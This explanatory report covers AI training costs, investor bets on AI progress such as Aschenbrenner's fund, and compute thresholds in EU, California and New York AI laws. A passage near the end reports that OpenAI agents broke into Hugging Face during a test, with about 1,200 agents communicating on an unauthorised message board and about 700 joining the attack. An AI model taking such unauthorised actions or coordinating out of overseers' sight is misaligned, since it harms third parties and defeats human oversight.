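The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and $2 was an assumed rental price. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of owning the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history.

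On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its own reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, the largest one-day loss of market value any company had ever had.

Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the cost of another training run is fairer than comparing it, as many commentators did, with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centers. Those data centers also serve customers, run experiments and train many other models. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100 hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which would cost $62 million at the same $2 per hour, or 11 times DeepSeek's figure. The 6 × N × D formula gives nearly the same ratio. V3, with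 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the Llama model.

An elevenfold saving is large, but Llama 3.1 was unusually inefficient for its time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued within days that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Amodei, a competitor, had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the estimates that efficiency improves several-fold a year support it.

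The timing also suggests that investors weren't responding only to the cost figure, which DeepSeek had published a month before Nvidia's shares fell. R1, its low price and the publicity were new in late January.

Even an investor who understood the figure perfectly could have drawn either of two opposite conclusions. If AI work needs less compute, companies might buy fewer chips, or the lower price might attract so many new uses that they buy more. Suppose the compute needed for each piece of work falls by a factor of e, the price falls with it, and customers respond by asking for e^ε times as much work, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. The number of chips needed then changes by a factor of e^(ε − 1). For a tenfold efficiency gain:

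| Elasticity (ε) | Work demanded | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

Investors who sold Nvidia because of the efficiency gain were in effect betting on an elasticity below 1. Microsoft's Satya Nadella suggested the opposite by posting about the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Measuring the efficiency gain (e) can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't reveal the elasticity (ε).

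Chip demand kept growing, so investors who sold because they expected chip sales to fall were wrong. Nvidia's revenue was $147.8 billion in the first nine months of its next financial year, more than the $130.5 billion of the whole previous year, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. This growth doesn't prove that the elasticity is above 1, because reasoning models, which write far more tokens per answer, were spreading at the same time, and companies might have bought even more chips without the efficiency gain.

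### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known attempt to invest on AI trends began with an essay. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which runs to 165 pages. Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half. Half an order of magnitude is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, so effective compute was growing by

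10^(0.5 + 0.5) = 10× a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that growth in computing power and gains in algorithmic efficiency would together increase effective compute 10,000× in the four years after GPT-4. He added a third category, "unhobbling", for gains such as letting a model use tools or reason at length. He argued that a similar increase had separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, and that another could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

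The total depends heavily on the efficiency term, which is the least certain. The total four-year gain is about 660× if efficiency improves by 1.6× a year, and 1,000,000× if it improves by 10× a year. The last step is weaker still, because there is no formula for how much effective compute it takes to replace a researcher.

The essay's forecasts have nevertheless done well. The Free Press quotes its prediction that "by 2025/26, these machines will outpace many college graduates." *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article in which Stephen Witt lists others he considers to have come true: that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defense budget, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, and that traditional software firms would struggle. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review from May 2026, found the essay more convincing on computing and energy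 than on politics, where looser export controls and commercial deals didn't fit the security crackdown it forecast.

This pattern makes sense, because computing and energy were the areas where Aschenbrenner had trends to extend. The essay's revenue forecast was somewhat early. It predicted that a large technology company would be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by about mid-2026, and Anthropic had reached $81 billion by October. The forecast of an automated AI researcher by 2027 is still open.

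### From the essay to the fund

Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, in 2024. Its initial capital was just over $100 million according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), or roughly $225 million according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). If AI companies were going to need ten times the effective compute every year, they would have to buy a lot of chips, memory and electricity, so the fund bought shares in companies that sold these. It also shorted software companies, betting that their shares would fall.

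This worked well for two years. Varun reports gains of 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, and 439% in 2026 before the crash.

In July 2026, shares in memory-chip companies fell by around 30%. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes what happened next. The fund had borrowed to buy more shares, so when prices fell, its banks demanded more collateral. It sold shares to raise the cash, which lowered prices further, while rival traders who had worked out its positions bet against them. Citadel, a larger hedge fund, then bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below market value. The fund lost 67% that month.

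According to 晓静's account of Aschenbrenner's latest letter to investors, the fund owned shares worth about 1.6 times its capital and had shorted shares worth about as much as its capital. A simplified calculation shows how that could produce such a loss. If the shares it owned fell by 30%, it would lose 48% of its capital, and if the shares it had shorted rose by 20%, it would lose another 20%, for a total of 68%. Shares in some of the software and outsourcing companies it had shorted rose by 30–50%. Roytburg gives a much higher figure for borrowing, three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. If the whole fund had borrowed that much, a 30% fall would have wiped out its capital, so the figure probably applied to only part of the portfolio, if it is right at all.

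None of this required AI progress to slow down. The best ECI score rose from 162.5 in June to 166 in September, and the fund lost 65% over the same quarter. The Decoder argues that Aschenbrenner's thesis may be correct and that the timing and the borrowing were the mistakes. The Free Press compares the fund's approach to "going full Kelly", after a formula for the size of a bet. In its simplest form the formula is

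size of position = expected return above interest / variance of returns

where a position of 1 means investing all of one's capital without borrowing. With an expected return of 60% and volatility of 60%, the formula gives 0.6 / 0.36, or about 1.7 times capital. If the true expected return is 30%, the right size is half that. A trend in AI capability might help an investor estimate the return, but it contains no information about how far memory-chip shares can fall in a month.

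The fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. This is consistent with Varun's figure, since a 439% gain followed by a 65% loss leaves a gain of 89%. But anyone who had invested at the end of June had lost 65%. Much of the fund's remaining value was in Anthropic, which it had bought into at a valuation of about $60 billion. The stake had risen about 14.8-fold in value by Anthropic's IPO. Aschenbrenner had tried to sell $3.5 billion of it during the crisis, but the deal fell through.

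By 30 September, the fund Situational Awareness had reinvested in AI infrastructure. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian computing company whose shares fell by 58% in October. The filing shows only what the fund owned on one day, but if it kept its stake through October, it lost about $255 million.

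### A trillion dollars by the end of 2027

Aschenbrenner's letter of 24 November 2026 is an unusually explicit attempt to translate AI progress measures into company revenue. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports the forecast that attracted the most attention, but the investment case depends more on what Aschenbrenner expects in 2027.

The argument starts from METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with about 80% of the speed-up coming from AI assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around METR's figure as about 1.3× to 3×. Aschenbrenner concluded that algorithmic progress was running at 2 to 3 times its old speed, and AI progress overall at 1.5 to 2 times. The two ranges fit together if hardware and algorithms used to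 contribute equally, as they do in 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), which reports the letter's figure of roughly 3× a year from each. If algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of s and hardware doesn't, then

overall speed-up = (1 + s) / 2

which is 1.5 for s = 2 and 2 for s = 3. METR's wider range would put s anywhere from 1.6 to 5.

Aschenbrenner then predicted that 2027 would bring as much progress as two to six ordinary years, with a median of three. This prediction assumes that the speed-up keeps growing. The letter forecasts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. Aschenbrenner concedes that the curve behind this forecast is a hypothesis and was not fitted to data. He adds that researchers who write 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need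 scarce chips.

The next step is to convert progress into revenue. Professional investors expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach $120–200 billion by the end of 2027, up from $81 billion in October 2026. Aschenbrenner says these expectations allow for only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's progress. This implies that a normal year of progress multiplies revenue by about four. Three such years would multiply it by about 64, taking Anthropic's annualised revenue alone past $5 trillion.

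Aschenbrenner's "naive model" gives $6.3 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, a figure he doesn't believe. Allowing for how slowly businesses adopt new tools lowers it to about $2 trillion, and his actual forecast is more than $1 trillion. The judgment about adoption cut the estimate by more than two thirds, so it contributed more to the final number than the measurements did.

The forecast requires combined revenue to grow about sevenfold in little more than a year. That isn't absurd, since Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026 and would grow sixfold if that rate lasted for 14 months. But revenue growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that a fixed ratio between progress and revenue is hard to defend.

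Aschenbrenner gives two illustrations of where the money could come from, one of which is 50,000 people who each use $20 million worth of Claude a year. His own hedge fund was spending at a rate of about $18 million a year in November, so such customers exist, but one fund is far short of 50,000 users.

### Do prices respond to AI progress?

Economists have tested whether markets react when AI improves. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) studied American listed companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They scored each company's exposure by how many of its employees' tasks generative AI could help with or take over. In the two weeks after the release, the most exposed companies' shares returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than those of the least exposed, or roughly 4 points over ten trading days. The main objection is that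 the study covers a single event. Exposed companies also share other traits, such as having many office workers, so any unrelated news that favored such companies in those two weeks would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. After the typical release, long-term yields on government, inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks. The movements were statistically significant and largest for long-term bonds. But it is hard to be sure that AI was the cause, because there were few releases and bond markets also respond to inflation figures and central banks over several weeks.

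The direction of this result is surprising, because a standard argument predicts that yields should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set it out in 2023, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. It uses a textbook formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

r = δ + γ × g

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is how much they discount the future. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so interest rates must be higher to persuade them to. With δ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, since people have less reason to save if they may not survive. Long-term real rates were low in early 2023, so Chow, Halperin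 and Mazlish concluded that markets expected neither rapid growth nor extinction soon.

They also found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. An investor who expects faster growth than the market does can bet against long-term bonds, and can profit if yields rise before the technology arrives. If the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by about 44%.

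The main objection is that bond prices may reveal little about AI. Pension funds and central banks hold bonds for reasons unrelated to their views on growth. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more, which would push rates down. Andrews and Farboodi use a similar formula to interpret their result. Under that interpretation, investors responded to new models by expecting slower growth or by thinking extreme outcomes less likely, including both extinction and an end to scarcity. It seems odd that a better model would make investors expect less from AI, unless they had hoped for an even better one. In his letter, Aschenbrenner takes the conventional view that superintelligence will raise real rates.

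### Why a better model may not earn more

AI companies' share prices depend on future profits, which competition can take away even while their models keep improving. Cassidy (2026) points out in *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？* that the optimistic case assumes American companies will dominate AI and customers will pay high prices for the best models.

R1 undercut that assumption by offering performance close to o1's for less than a twentieth of the price, about four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. When the price of a given capability falls by 5× a year, a company that doesn't improve its product has to sell five times as much each year to keep its revenue level. It can avoid this only by releasing better models and charging more for them until rivals catch up.

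Whether a model earns back its training cost can therefore depend on how long it stays ahead of its rivals. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $150 million a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it and the profit disappears. It would earn $1.35 billion over a nine-month lead, enough to cover the training cost, but only $600 million over a four-month lead.

On the podcast Odd Lots, guests from METR put the best Chinese models 9 to 12 months behind the best American ones by time horizon, and said that ordinary benchmark scores make the gap look smaller. American companies also compete with each other, and in September 2026 OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was equivalent to less than two months of progress.

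Aschenbrenner thinks the leading AI companies will keep their profits. He compares them to makers of jet engines rather than to airlines, because each new model can do work that the previous one couldn't. He cites as evidence Anthropic's gross margin of 86% on running its models, or 42% after the cost of training compute. Those margins show that Anthropic had pricing power in 2026, but not how long it will last.

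Aschenbrenner is much less optimistic about the companies that profited first from AI. The letter predicts that Nvidia may not survive in its present form, because AI systems will learn to design chips and write the software that now ties customers to Nvidia's products. It also predicts that more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 index would lose most of their value. Many investors own Nvidia because they expect AI to keep improving, but Aschenbrenner expects those improvements to end Nvidia's advantage.

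## How well does training compute pick out the models that laws should cover?

Training compute is a worse guide to which models need regulating than it was when legislators chose it. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier models. A compute threshold can still be a simple first filter if the law has another way to cover the models that the threshold misses, as the EU's AI Act does but California's law does not.

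### Why legislators chose a count of operations

Legislators wanted rules for models that didn't exist yet, and training compute is one of the few things a developer knows about a model in advance. Once a company has picked the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the formula 6 × N × D gives a fair estimate of the compute. A law can therefore impose duties before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

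Regulators can also check training compute easily if they can see the developer's records of chips and hours. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake", but outsiders have to estimate it, and even Epoch AI's estimates can be off by a factor of 31 when a company discloses little.

Compute also tracked capability well when these laws took shape. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance up to early 2025 to compute. Training cost rose with compute too. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier for Llama 3.1, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $16 million and 10²⁶ about $160 million, so either threshold would have spared universities and most startups without lawmakers having to define those groups.

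The 10²⁶ threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. It was about five times Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so it exceeded that of the known models of the time, but nobody had shown that danger begins there. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then California's legislators had used the same number in SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) quotes Newsom's request for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

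### What each threshold triggers

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often set a high compute threshold. The two state laws discussed here set theirs ten times as high as the EU's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, while the other state law and the EU's are already in force.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
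| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new model and reports safety incidents. Large ones also publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of risk from using models internally |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

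Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so treats it as a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer can argue when it notifies the Commission that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties for systemic-risk models apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users.

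The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have a few months to object.

California's threshold lacks this flexibility. An early version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust who was covered. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first are due by 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and only the legislature can act on them. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as the way the law will evolve with the industry. That seems optimistic, because the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

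Legislators added the revenue test to the bill to protect small companies. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a threshold of $100 million a year, which the final law raised to $500 million. According to the National Law Review, the figure covers the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates, so a company can't get under the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. A developer also comes under the law as soon as it starts a training run meant to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

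Both the EU and California count later training toward their compute thresholds. SB 53 adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. The AI Act's recitals also include the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a company modifies somebody else's model, the Commission's guidelines treat it as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 has no such rule, and its wording doesn't make clear whether a company that adds a little training to a 10²⁶ FLOP open-weight model becomes a frontier developer.

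### How fast a threshold erodes

A fixed threshold covers less capability each year, because developers need less compute to reach any given level. If efficiency improves by a factor of g a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold in

t = log(10) / log(g) years

The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The rates are the estimates discussed earlier. The 60× rate applies only to developers catching up with a rival.

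| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 years | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10× | 1 year | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60× | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

New York's law takes effect fifteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the signing will take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time New York's law takes effect. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the same capability will take about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

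Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ therefore gains between seven months and about five years. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically each year, but legislators would have to pick a rate. After three years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ if it were divided by 3 each year, and 10²³ if it were divided by 10. The Commission uses 10²³ to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so the faster schedule would by then cover nearly every serious language model.

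Orrick warns of the opposite problem, that cheaper computing will push ever more models over a fixed threshold. According to Rijo, Epoch AI had already counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Over time, a fixed threshold can cover more large models that are no longer remarkable while also missing more small models that would have been remarkable when the law passed. California's legislators expected the latter problem. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

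### Anthropic's disclosure

The best evidence that this has begun to happen came on 4 December 2026 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that people outside the company overestimate Claude's training compute. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some considerably less, and credited algorithmic improvements for many recent gains. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, relays a later clarification that these totals include post-training.

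McCandlish said only "most" and didn't give a figure for each model, so the strongest ones could be above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that several earlier Opus models took less. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and now thinks that was too high. So a careful outsider's estimate for some of the world's most widely used models was probably too high by a factor of three or more.

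Nesov also suggests that Anthropic may have trained one of the smaller models, Opus 4.8, partly on the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. This is only a guess. If developers can build a frontier model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP only by training it on a bigger model's outputs, a law that covers the bigger model still covers the source of the capability. But if they can do it without a bigger model, a company could reach the frontier without ever training a model that the law covers.

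Anthropic probably can't avoid SB 53 this way, because a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP makes it a frontier developer. But many of the duties apply to individual models. For example, a Claude model below the threshold needs no transparency report, however capable it is.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the break-in serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish also blamed the law's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for leaving the incident uncovered. SB 53's definition of a critical incident is at least as plausible an explanation. The law mostly defines such incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in at a software company would not normally qualify,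 whatever the size of the model.

Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in Europe. The EU's lower compute threshold may not be the reason, because the EU also defines a serious incident more broadly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request a month after the break-in.

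### The dispute over 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that those developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the testing requirement would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

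In October, an Anthropic draft bill began circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as accepting that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

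Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports two parts of his argument. The proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, so it would cover developers far from the frontier. Safety rules also have fixed costs, which rich companies can absorb more easily than smaller rivals.

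McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first part. If models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026, some frontier models used less than ten times as much compute as a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though claiming to be more efficient is also good publicity for a company that is selling shares.

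The second part of Sacks's objection is stronger than the revenue test suggests. A company with $500 million in revenue earns about 0.6% of what Anthropic did in October 2026. Using 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million at the earlier price, and that cost falls by roughly a third each year as chips improve. Almost any company of that size that seriously trains its own models could cross the compute threshold, so the revenue and spending tests would mostly determine which companies are covered. Raising the revenue and spending limits would answer Sacks's objection without exempting the efficient models that McCandlish describes.

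Whether the fixed costs would hurt a company of that size depends on how much testing it has to do. OpenAI and its partners, including two government institutes, spent 5,000 hours trying to make GPT-5 misbehave before its release, according to Rijo. That is about two and a half years of work for one person, which a company with $500 million in revenue could afford. A startup with ten employees couldn't easily afford it, but Anthropic's June proposal wouldn't cover a company that small.

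### What the count leaves out

Distillation most directly breaks the link between training compute and capability. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a larger model trained with 10²⁶, the small model may gain much of the larger one's ability, even though its own training compute is a hundredth of the California threshold.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does, barely raises the small model's total. If the larger model has 50 billion active parameters, it uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so generating 100 billion tokens of training data adds 10²² FLOP, or 1%, to that total. To cover the small model, a law would have to count the compute used to train the larger one or mention distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model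 if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

A training total also leaves out the computing a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models do better when they write more before answering, so a model that is harmless when it writes little can be dangerous when it writes more. Adding this computing to the total wouldn't solve the problem, because even heavy use can add very little. A thousand agents running on the same 50-billion-parameter model, each writing 10 million tokens, would use 10²¹ FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of the California threshold.

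Training compute also doesn't reflect how a model is used within a larger system. A developer can give a model tools, connect it to other models or run many copies together without further training. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Measuring one model's training compute would not have distinguished a single agent from that group.

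Specialised models can be risky even when trained with much less compute, so Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A wasteful developer can also use a lot of compute to train a model that isn't very capable. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models, which suggests how large the waste can be.

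### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that governments should use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which safety measures a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, also favoured combining compute with other measures.

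This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because a company can tell the regulator that its model was caught by mistake, and later checks can release it. The EU has a formal process for this. It is a weaker answer to McCandlish's evidence, because later checks can't find a model that the filter missed. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and impose light duties, with heavier duties depending on the results of the later checks.

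By that standard the EU's design is sound, though it imposes heavy duties unless the developer successfully argues against them. SB 53 has light duties and a high threshold, which made sense while 10²⁶ FLOP was a reasonable sign of a frontier model. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the state experts' recommendations from November, which go further and include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and use. A rule that applies to every company needs no threshold, but if the tests are expensive, the state would still have to choose whom to test first.

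### Spending, revenue, capability, users and rank

The alternatives to compute make different mistakes. The table applies them to four imaginary models. The first two are equally capable leading models that each took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. One comes from a company with large sales, and the other from a company that spends $2 billion a year on research but sells nothing. The third is a distilled copy, a startup's imitation of a leading model that is almost as capable but took only 10²⁴ FLOP. The fourth is an outdated model that the company with large sales trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In this example, the largest training run by anyone took 10²⁷ FLOP.

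| Threshold | Leading model, large sales | Leading model, no sales | Distilled copy | Outdated large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| $500 million in revenue | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Test of dangerous capabilities | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed |
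| 10,000 business users | Covered | Missed | If it sells | If still in use |
| A tenth of the largest training run | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Capability close to the leader's | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed |

A spending threshold can apply to one training run or to a company's whole research budget, and the two amounts differ greatly. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* used the cost of a run, covering some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at market prices. A fixed spending threshold becomes less restrictive faster than a fixed FLOP threshold, because the same money also buys about 49% more computing each year. With efficiency improving 3× a year, the effective compute available below the spending threshold grows about 4.5× a year. It therefore increases tenfold in about eighteen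 months, compared with 2.1 years under a FLOP threshold.

A threshold on a company's whole research budget doesn't depend on the size of any single training run. That is an advantage when final training runs use a small share of research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. But the threshold could miss an efficient company outside the leading labs. DeepSeek might well have been spending less than $1 billion a year on research when it released R1, going by SemiAnalysis's estimate of its chip spending. A company that does many kinds of research could also dispute which kinds count as AI.

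Revenue is the easiest of these numbers to audit and indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it doesn't measure danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has tests that would cover such a company, including a valuation above $10 billion and more than $1 billion raised for AI development.

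Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, and they are the only absolute standard in the table that catches the distilled copy. But there are many thousands of public models, so somebody still needs a filter to decide which ones to test. The law would also reward careless testing unless an outsider did it, because a developer that tries hard to find a dangerous ability is more likely to find one and come under the law. General scores are too imprecise to replace these tests. For example, if the legal threshold were 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5 would be about equally likely to fall on either side of it.

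Proposals that choose which models to cover by capability often leave the details for later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for federal rules for specifying how they would override state laws in far more detail than its thresholds or methods of measurement.

Counting users works best for harms that grow with reach, such as a popular chatbot giving bad medical advice. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once 10,000 registered business users have access to it, and the Commission can weigh this when it designates a model. User numbers don't help with a model that a company only uses internally or is still testing, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Users are also hard to count for open-weight models, which people can copy and run without telling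 anyone.

A relative threshold moves with the frontier. Epoch's rule, for example, counts the ten largest models by training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead defines frontier models by capability, as those that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A relative rule keeps the number of covered models manageable without regular amendments. But a developer can't know before training whether its model will qualify, particularly while rivals keep their compute secret. Models also lose coverage as others overtake them. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when a relative threshold may no longer cover it.

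## How do governments measure their lead over rivals, and what do they do with the result?

A government can express its lead in AI as the number of months a rival's models are behind, as a share of the world's computing power, or as the difference in what each side charges for equal performance. For the United States and China, the three measures give very different results. By most estimates, Chinese models were four to eight months behind in 2026. China had perhaps a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States, and its models were often cheaper. American officials and their critics cite all of these numbers in arguments about chip exports, but the export rules are based on chip counts.

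### Months, machines and prices

According to Epoch AI, every model that led the ECI from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7.

The estimated lag in months depends on when it is measured. In July 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed the score that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached four months earlier. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 still scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released in April, so eight months was also a reasonable estimate by then.

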